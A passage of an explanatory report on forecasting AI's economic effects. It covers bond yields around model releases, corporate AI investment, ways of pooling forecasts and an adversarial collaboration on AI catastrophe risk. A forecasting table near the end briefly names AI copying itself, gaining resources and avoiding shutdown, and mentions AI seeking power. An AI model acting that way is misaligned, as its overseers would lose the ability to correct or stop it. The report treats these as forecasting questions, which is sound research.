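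The yield therefore rose by about 1.4 points in less than four years. If AI caused the whole rise, the example above would imply that investors' probability of 30% growth had gone from zero to about a third. If AI caused half of it, the probability would now be about 19%. Either would be a large change of opinion, but the rise has several other plausible explanations.

Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains much of the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic. Governments have also borrowed heavily, and investors expect them to borrow more, which leaves less of the world's savings for other borrowers. Companies want more money to invest too. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, which he believed was the largest ever from a company with a good credit rating, and thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably already raising rates.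 AI would then be part of the cause, but a company can borrow for a data centre because it expects ordinary profits, without anyone expecting the economy to grow by 30% a year.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate these causes. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, and added up how much it moved in the three days around each piece of important news. Many estimates put this rate about one percentage point higher than in 2020. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, while AI news and US central bank meetings accounted for none of it. They call the rest a puzzle. Their method can't rule out AI, because investors may have changed their minds gradually as they saw colleagues use it, without reacting much on the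 day of a release.

Central bankers disagree on whether AI should raise or lower the natural rate. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has slightly raised his estimate of it because he expects AI to increase productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to cut companies' costs and hold down inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower rate.

The productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s gives another reason for doubt. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, roughly twice as fast as before. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) concludes from that period that real rates should be higher than they are now if a similar boom is coming. If that is right, investors may not be expecting even a repeat of the 1990s, let alone an industrial revolution.

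It is a coincidence that the August yield is almost exactly the 3% that the example gives for a world without AI. The formula would also have given about 3% in March 2022, when the actual yield was below zero. It leaves out population ageing, demand for safe investments and central-bank policy, which can all move real rates by several percentage points. Only a very large departure from normal would therefore be good evidence about AI.

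We can still compare yields with other forecasts. LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of explosive growth, which would raise the thirty-year yield by at most 0.7 points, and by less if the growth came late in the period. Bond prices therefore can't show whether investors hold this view today. A 90% chance of explosive growth within ten years would put the yield above 10%, so investors don't expect that unless something else is keeping the yield down.

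### Unequal gains and new goods

An unequal boom could hold yields down. If only the owners of AI companies expect to get rich, everyone else still has reason to save. People who expect AI to take their jobs may even save more.

Chow and colleagues made two replies to this objection in their essay. They argued that rich investors influence bond prices more than poor ones do, so rich investors' wish to spend future wealth early should still push rates up. They also argued that growth of 30% a year would hardly be possible unless most people benefited. The second reply is weaker, because in Korinek's model productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

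The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which the first reply fails too. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky investments such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less, even though the economy grows faster.

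Suppose owners expect their consumption to grow by 11% a year and workers expect theirs to shrink by 2% a year. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, owners would lend only at 12% or more, while workers would accept −1%. If owners could borrow freely against their future wealth, they would borrow the workers' savings and bid the rate up. The rate stays low only if owners can't borrow enough or don't want to spend the money early. This is a serious objection, because banks limit what people can borrow against gains that may never come, and very rich people already have more than they spend. But it depends on most savers missing out on the boom.

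Another objection is about what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes each extra dollar less useful, but having new goods to buy may not. Alzheimer's disease has no cure today, but someone who thinks AI will produce an expensive one by 2045 has a good reason to save for it, even if she also expects to be much richer.

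Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might not rise at all if new goods kept an extra dollar as valuable as it is now, or if people cared only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone leaves those comparisons unchanged. Both cases are extreme. People who are 500 times richer could buy a new cure and still have plenty left over, so new goods seem more likely to reduce the rise in rates than to prevent it. Neither case affects the argument about extinction, because people have no reason to save for a year in which nobody will be alive.

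### Whether markets could get this wrong

If investors have failed to foresee a rise in growth, anyone who does foresee it can profit by borrowing a thirty-year bond, selling it, and buying it back at a lower price once others realise that growth is about to rise. Chow and colleagues estimate that investors could make about $1 trillion from such a mistake in the US government bond market alone. They think it is reasonable to start by assuming that the market is right, because there is so much to gain if it is wrong.

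An investor who bets that AI will push up interest rates can profit before AI transforms the economy. A sceptic might object that her winnings, like those from a bet on AGI in a prediction market, would be worth little to her after that. But suppose investors give a 10% chance that growth will jump in ten years, so she can sell the bond in the example for 37 cents. If they raise that to 50% five years later, she can buy it back for 24 cents, leaving her five years to spend the profit before the jump. She fails only if others change their minds at the last moment, or if yields fall for some other reason and she runs out of money first. Real interest rates fell for decades before 2020, so people who bet on a rise often lost money for years.

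That risk also limits how far a few traders can move the price. Governments have borrowed tens of trillions of dollars, and whatever pension funds and insurers think about AI, they hold long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised. A hedge fund convinced that AI will transform the economy can sell only as many bonds as its lenders allow. If ordinary savers don't share its view, the price may hardly change. The argument therefore works best when many savers and investors have formed an opinion about AI.

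In January 2023, ChatGPT was about six weeks old, and most fund managers had probably never considered what growth of 30% a year would do to a bond. Ignorance is a much less convincing explanation for the level of interest rates in 2026. Companies are investing tens of billions of dollars in the expectation of very capable AI, and Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields shift around the time major AI models are released. The direction of those shifts is hard to explain, but they suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI.

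Investors can pay attention to something unprecedented and still misjudge it. US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, weeks after China locked down Wuhan because of COVID-19, and then fell by about a third in just over a month. Investors had read about the virus, but most hadn't worked out what it would mean for the economy. They may likewise have thought hard about which AI companies will make money without asking what happens to the value of a dollar if everyone becomes hundreds of times richer.

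Short-selling an inflation-protected bond like the one in the example would have paid off so far. Such a bond lost about a quarter of its value, after adjusting for inflation, between the end of 2022 and August 2026. This doesn't show that the market was wrong about AI, because government debt or central banks may have caused the loss. In March 2026, Halperin still thought markets weren't expecting 30% growth in the next ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty, although he considers such growth quite possible eventually if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

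## How bond and share prices react to AI news

The level of interest rates depends on so many things that AI's effect on it is hard to isolate. Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how bond yields changed around the release dates of new AI models. Other influences should roughly cancel out over many releases, unless something else regularly happens at the same time.

The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%, which is a lot for one of the most heavily traded assets in the world.

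The direction is puzzling because, in the standard theory, a better AI model should push real yields up, whether it makes investors expect faster growth or extinction. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought any effect they found might be a rise in growth expectations.

### Good news, bad news and chance

Yields move every day, so they would fall around some sets of 30 dates by chance. Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check for this. They drew random dates, as many in each year as there were real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. They did this 5,000 times and counted how often the random dates gave a result as extreme as the real ones.

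This test treats the timing of releases within a year as random, which is wrong if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

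Some releases disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi also sorted them using Metaculus's harder AGI question. They counted a release as good news about the pace of AI if the median date moved closer between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as bad news if the date moved further away. This gave 17 good-news and 13 bad-news releases. The table shows p-values for the change in yields, corrected for the number of bonds they tested.

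| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Time shift, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields around good news are hard to explain by chance, at least in the shorter window. In that window, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount. For ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the correlation was 0.61, but in the longer window it was only 0.22, a correlation that chance could easily produce.

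Bad news about AI didn't raise bond yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases they counted as bad news were only less good. Metaculus forecasters' probability of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability has been above 95% since then.

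The finding also holds in a larger sample. The 2025 version covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 by five companies, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. The new version adds the releases of 2025, moves DeepSeek to a supplementary test, and uses a regression to separate releases that came close together. Yields also fell around good-news releases when 2025 was analysed separately, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few events. This is better evidence against a fluke than another test on the old data would be, because none of the 2025 releases was in the original main sample.

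The interpretation has changed more. In their September 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi took the falls to mean that investors expected slower growth, saw less chance of an extreme outcome, or both. They now also discuss several explanations in which investors expect faster growth, and say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

### Overlapping windows and early movements

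Thirty releases is a small sample, and the windows around them overlap. Each window covers the release day and the 30 trading days either side of it. Together the windows total 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 820 trading days, so the average day falls in more than two windows. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week. The regression can separate their effects only by assuming that every release affects yields in the same way and that the effects add up.

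Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers often see a model early. METR, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Leaks from testers could explain a fall in the last week, but they less convincingly explain one that begins two or three weeks ahead.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether AI companies simply tend to release models when yields are falling for other reasons. They drew their random comparison dates from lists of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, government bond auctions and technology conferences. At long maturities, the falls in yields around good-news releases were still unusually large compared with those dates. Leaving out any single release made little difference, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But the result stops being statistically significant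 when certain sets of two or three releases are left out.

### From a fall in yields to a change in beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, similar to the formula for the real interest rate, to estimate what investors would have to believe. They look at forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting in the future. The forward rate for loans starting in ten years fell by about 0.098 points more around an average release than around other dates.

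If people's dislike of uneven consumption, γ, is 2, each point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. A fall of 0.098 points then means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. If their growth forecast didn't change, the yearly chance they assigned to either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters must have fallen by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates more for longer loans, but the paper found almost no sign of that.

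These changes are small individually, but over 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of yearly growth, or 2.93 points of yearly risk. If the changes reflect falling risk, investors must have started with a risk of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over thirty years, because a probability can't fall below zero. Very few investors can have believed the risk was that high in 2022. The total probably includes some double counting, because when three companies release models in one week, the average includes nearly the same fall three times.

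Another result counts against explaining everything by extreme outcomes. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change around the releases for bonds with nine or more years to run, though the change was only marginally significant.

That leaves lower expected growth as the simplest explanation. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that investors may fear that AI will displace workers and hold back total consumption, but she stressed that she and Andrews have no specific evidence for this. It would be odd for investors to grow gloomier about the economy after nearly every impressive model release, so economists have looked for other explanations.

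### Why good news for growth might lower yields

One reason comes from Maresca's model, in which shareholders gain but buyers of safe bonds do not. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, bond yields in the model fall slightly at every maturity, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

If investors believed this, we might expect share prices to rise on good AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found that, around such news, the S&P 500 index and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved as they do around random dates. But this is weak evidence against Maresca, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and a higher required return holds share prices down even when profits grow.

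Whether expecting AI raises or lowers interest rates also depends on the model. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*) assumed that each household's share of AI's labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. In that model, expecting this raised interest rates well before the AI existed.

Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* that if AI moves income towards rich people, who save a larger part of it, total saving rises and interest rates can fall. In the January version, Caballero emphasised that growing wealth among owners of capital lowers the return they require. Andrews and Farboodi cite this as a reason for bond yields to fall on good AI news.

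The July version fits their results less well. In it, companies compete for money while they build, so interest rates rise during the boom and fall only after the economy has far more capital. Good AI news should therefore raise rates for the next few years and lower them for the distant future. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields also fell sharply at short maturities, and yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at those maturities around good news.

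A third explanation is that growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue depends much more on growth than government spending does. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth should do the opposite, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

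One estimate is that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower bond yields by about 0.7 points. If so, yields would fall by 0.1 points if investors expected only about 0.014 points of extra annual growth. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the article that gives this estimate also gives 1.01 points for the same scenario, and because Congress could use the windfall from faster growth for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

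If investors thought the government was safer, insurance against its default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance changed little around the releases, although five-year yields fell. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to the term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for years. A lower term premium is consistent with safer public finances, but also with a general rise in demand for long-term bonds. If PIMCO is right, changes in expected growth can explain at most about half of the fall in long-term yields.

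### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, for a sample of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Within 15 trading days of a closed release, thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend, but after an open release they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. When all the releases were pooled, the effect was roughly zero.

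The opposite signs for open and closed models are hard to explain if investors are reacting only to better AI, because both kinds use similar technology. Investors may care more about who gets the benefit. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones spread the gains more widely, which fits Maresca's newer model quite well. Open models also let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may need to borrow.

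Björkegren also divided the releases in several other ways, including by performance, country of origin and movement of the Metaculus date, and found no meaningful differences. The Metaculus result counts against Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the falls were concentrated around releases that moved the date closer. Their supplementary test, which adds 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, still shows a fall around good news, but a less significant one.

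A researcher who divides a small sample in several ways may find a difference by luck. If Björkegren tried five independent divisions, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.01 by accident is about 5%. His result for open and closed models passed that threshold, so luck is not the most likely explanation. The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some tests he could hardly distinguish that rise from the general trend.

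### What share prices can show

Investors can justify high share prices for AI companies without expecting AI to transform the economy. Suppose they want a return of 8% a year and expect the companies' payouts to shareholders to grow by 4% a year. Payouts of $200 billion next year, less than 1% of US output, would then justify a total share value of $5 trillion. AI companies could earn that $200 billion by taking business from other software firms, even if the economy grew at its usual rate.

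A transformation might not raise share prices much either. If AI raised both the growth of payouts and the return that investors demand by five percentage points, the same shares would still be worth $5 trillion. Fear of AI can also support share prices. Someone who worries that AI will take her job may buy AI shares as a kind of insurance, because they would probably do well if that happened.

A crash in share prices wouldn't prove that AI had failed. In Caballero's model, investors overestimate the return on AI for a while and fund a great deal of new capital. If companies build enough before investors correct their mistake, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the economy is permanently larger, with higher wages. If investors lose confidence too early, the economy returns to where it started.

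### What companies are spending

Companies can lose a lot of money by building data centres that nobody needs, so their spending is better evidence of what they believe than their announcements are. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US output |
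|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things like warehouses. For comparison, spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of output. In July 2026, after these forecasts, Amazon raised its spending plan for the year from $200 billion to about $220 billion, according to Fortune. Alphabet raised its plan that month from about $180 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. These increases bring the 2026 total to about $795 billion.

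Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. They assume a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would have just maintained a stock of $620 billion. The $2,452 billion that the companies spend from 2024 to 2027 is enough to raise the stock to about $1,670 billion and keep it there. In their model the right amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so managers must believe productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

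Because that sector made up only about 3% of the economy at the start, this adds about 5% to US output by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate but far below explosive growth. The result also relies on the spending figure for 2027, for which none of the companies has published a plan. With only the spending from 2024 to 2026, the same method gives a factor of about 2.0 and adds only about 3% to output.

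Wachter and Wachter reach much higher numbers by assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain in output to about 20% by 2030, and two would bring it to 58%. But they chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and the spending doesn't show that managers expect any further jump. The 58% figure therefore comes mostly from that assumption rather than from investment data.

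Even the 5% depends on managers being right. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers wanted. AI companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win most of the same market. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the implied rise in productivity still ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes it less likely that rivalry explains all the spending, but all five companies could still be too optimistic.

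They also show why such optimism might barely raise bond yields. They assume a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another jump. Even if AI made up nearly the whole economy, the safe interest rate would be only about half a percentage point higher than without AI, because the extra uncertainty would offset most of the effect of faster growth. Safer public finances could reduce the rise in government bond yields by another 0.2 to 0.4 points.

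In principle, economists could use bond prices to estimate when investors expect a transformation. If investors expected one in 2035, good news about it should change the value of a payment due in 2045 much more than that of a payment due in 2030. Economists could then look for the due date after which values start to react more strongly. But bond prices would have to respond far more to AI than to everything else, and economists would first need to agree whether news of faster progress should raise yields or lower them. Investors clearly react to AI, but there is no accepted way to estimate a date from their reactions.

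## How to compare and combine the sources

A bond yield, a growth rate and a date for AGI can't be averaged, so a reader who wants to form one view from all these sources first has to find out which of them forecast the same thing.

| Who answered | When | Event | Kind of event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | Capability | 50% by 2042 |
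| Other researchers in the same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Capability | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Capability | About 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI matters at least as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040 | Effect | 35% |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | Capability | 50% by October 2032 |
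| AI Futures Project | October 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher exists | Capability | Probably in 2027 |
| Economists | October 2025–February 2026 | US growth from 2045 to 2049 | Effect | 2.5% a year |
| Acemoglu | 2025 | Productivity gain from AI over ten years | Adoption and effect | 0.7% in total |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | April 2025 | Large economic and social effects | Adoption and effect | Decades away |
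| Bond investors | August 2026 | Growth of around 30% a year | Effect | Not confident of it within ten years |

### Real and apparent disagreements

Few of these forecasts are directly comparable. LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same weeks, so the three-year gap between their conditional dates for AGI reflects a real, if small, disagreement. For most other pairs of forecasts, it helps to ask whether one predicted event could happen without the other.

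HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would also meet LEAP's main definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. AGI should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, while the answers of LEAP's experts imply about a 25% chance of AGI by then. So the two groups disagree by more than their dates of 2042 and 2050 suggest. The size of the gap is uncertain, because AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and LEAP's forecasts include the time its panellists will take to agree that AGI exists. The researchers who were asked about occupations gave a date late enough not to conflict with LEAP's.

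LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, but their other answers imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. Both figures can be right, since AI could transform the world without being AGI. Some of the difference may also arise because the 35% is an average and the 22% comes from medians.

The AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts clearly disagree about the next few years. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that can replace the world's best AI researchers in 2027. Such an AI could surely do a day's programming, but LEAP's median expert did not expect AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2030. LEAP's experts answered about five months before METR reported on progress inside Anthropic, so some may since have moved closer to the AI Futures Project's view.

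Other pairs only seem to disagree. An economist could think AI has a one-in-three chance of transforming the economy and still give 2.5% as her median forecast of growth, because half of the probability lies above the median. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if hospitals and courts then took decades to change.

### Sources that share evidence

Agreement among forecasts is convincing only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. Panellists, Metaculus users and traders read the same benchmark results, and often one another's forecasts. If METR has overestimated how fast AI is improving, many of them will expect AGI too soon.

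Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of c, averaging them is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, five forecasts are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Asking more people hardly helps, since with a correlation of 0.5, even forecasts from 1,580 researchers are equivalent to just under two independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AGI, but people who work in the same field and read the same things probably make many of the same errors.

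Some of the sources rely on one another or share authors. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to set how much computing power an automated coder would require. Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus dates to decide which model releases were good news. Several of the people who run LEAP also worked on the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. Their co-authors on that survey include Basil Halperin, who also co-wrote the essay on interest rates, and Philip Trammell, who reviewed the models of explosive growth. LEAP and the survey of economists use the same three scenarios, so one badly worded scenario could distort both, though sharing authors doesn't in itself make any of this work wrong.

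A reader can test whether forecasts depend on the same evidence by imagining one piece withdrawn and asking which forecasts would change. Without METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project would lose its biggest reason for moving its forecast to 2027, while LEAP's forecasts from the spring would stay the same. Bond prices and the Census Bureau's counts of firms come from people who were not trying to predict AGI, so errors in these data have different causes from errors in the forecasts. The data are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, but they may improve estimates of the size of AI's economic effects more than another expert panel would.

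### Incentives and selection

Most people who know a lot about AI have some stake in what others believe about it. Employees of AI companies may own shares that gain value when investors expect rapid progress. Safety organisations can raise money more easily when donors are worried. Well-known sceptics and enthusiasts would lose face by changing their minds.

These interests don't show who is wrong, but they are a reason to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Two examples are the *AI 2027* team's report that progress had fallen behind their scenario and Anthropic's warning about its own figures for merged code.

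People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe, which can make a profession nearly unanimous without any new evidence. Suppose half of all AI students think AI is dangerous, and those students are nine times as likely as the others to become safety researchers. Then 90% of safety researchers will think AI is dangerous, even if nothing they learn at work is relevant to the question. To find out how expertise changes people's views, someone would have to survey the same people before they entered the field and again years later.

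### Pooling several probabilities

Suppose three forecasters agree on what an event means and give it probabilities of 20%, 80% and 5%. The median is 20% and the mean is 35%. Another common method is to convert the probabilities to odds (0.25, 4 and about 0.053) and take their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. That gives odds of about 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

None of these rules is right in every case. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each of several rules is correct. The mean is correct if exactly one forecaster is describing the real situation and each is equally likely to be that one. In the paper's example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, and each source answers for one of them. Growth forecasts are somewhat similar if one economist assumes that AI can do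 every essential task, another assumes that it can't, and nobody knows which is true.

The geometric mean of odds is easiest to defend when forecasters have nearly the same evidence. With two forecasters, it also exactly corrects one kind of overconfidence, in which each reports odds of 16 to 1 when their separate evidence justifies only 4 to 1. But one tiny probability can dominate the result. If the third forecaster says 0.01% instead of 5%, the geometric mean falls from 27% to about 4%, while the mean falls only to 33% and the median stays at 20%. Few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked the public about extinction in two formats.

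The median protects well against careless or extreme answers. But it would still be 20% if the highest answer were 21%, so it can hide the views of a well-informed minority.

All three rules can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin for which every bias is equally likely. Someone who sees one flip land heads should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If two people saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, the combined forecast should be 3/4, although each person still says 2/3.

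Many researchers therefore "extremize" an average by moving it further from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always worse than the best possible combination. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds, in a model of forecasters with different information, that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would turn 27% into 19%.

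For AGI, there is less reason to extremize because forecasters share so much evidence. Moving the forecast away from 50% may also move it in the wrong direction. If the three forecasters had all started at 10% and then studied entirely separate evidence, 20% and 80% would both be increases, and combining all the evidence would give 81%. If they had started at 50%, the same three answers would give 5%. Choosing between those results requires knowing the starting points, which most surveys don't record. A reader who doesn't know how the forecasts are related would do better to report the range from 20% to 35% than to choose one rule and present its result as exact.

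### Updating on new evidence

The better one view predicted new evidence than the other did, the more that evidence should change a forecast. A reader might give a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, to the "fast view" that AI will soon transform the economy. Before seeing a repeat of Demirer and colleagues' software study, she estimates a 40% chance that finished products will catch up with code if the fast view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If they do catch up, she doubles her odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%, because that result was twice as likely if the fast view is right.

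If they don't, she should become less confident in the fast view. That result has a 60% chance if the fast view is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong, so her odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. She thinks the first result has a 25% chance and the second a 75% chance, so the average of her two possible updated probabilities is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%, the same as her current probability. People who expect next year's evidence to raise their probability on average should already have raised it.

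She must also avoid counting evidence again when other people repeat it. If five commentators cite the study and she doubles her odds for each of them, she will reach 32 to 3, or 91%, when the evidence justifies only 40%.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Even careful people may disagree about how likely an observation is under each view, or about what probabilities to start from. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why two groups disagreed so much about the danger from AI. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. They studied the risk of catastrophe, but their method could also work for disagreements about economic change.

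The organisers recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the opposing view.

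The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Arguments probably caused only part of this small convergence, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited growing attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

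Each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. Disagreement also commonly persists in other adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in them reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

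The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. They then made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, depending on the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "if not" figures from participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
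|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
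| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about METR was one of the best at reducing the disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics gave the event a 1% chance. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer than anything in 2023 to the real-world demonstration the sceptics wanted, though it isn't the same as an AI surviving and spreading without human help.

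Arithmetic partly explains why the expected changes are small. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later move to 1%, because that possibility alone would put her average above 0.1%. The groups also looked for different evidence. Apart from the risk estimates of people they already trusted, the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and AI seeking power in practice. Growth of 4% wouldn't change the median member's estimate in either group, so economic data before 2030 could settle much of the argument about growth without changing the argument about catastrophe.

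The two groups agreed more about the long run. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will think better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly capable AI would gain power over the world.

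### Deferring to groups and trusting arguments

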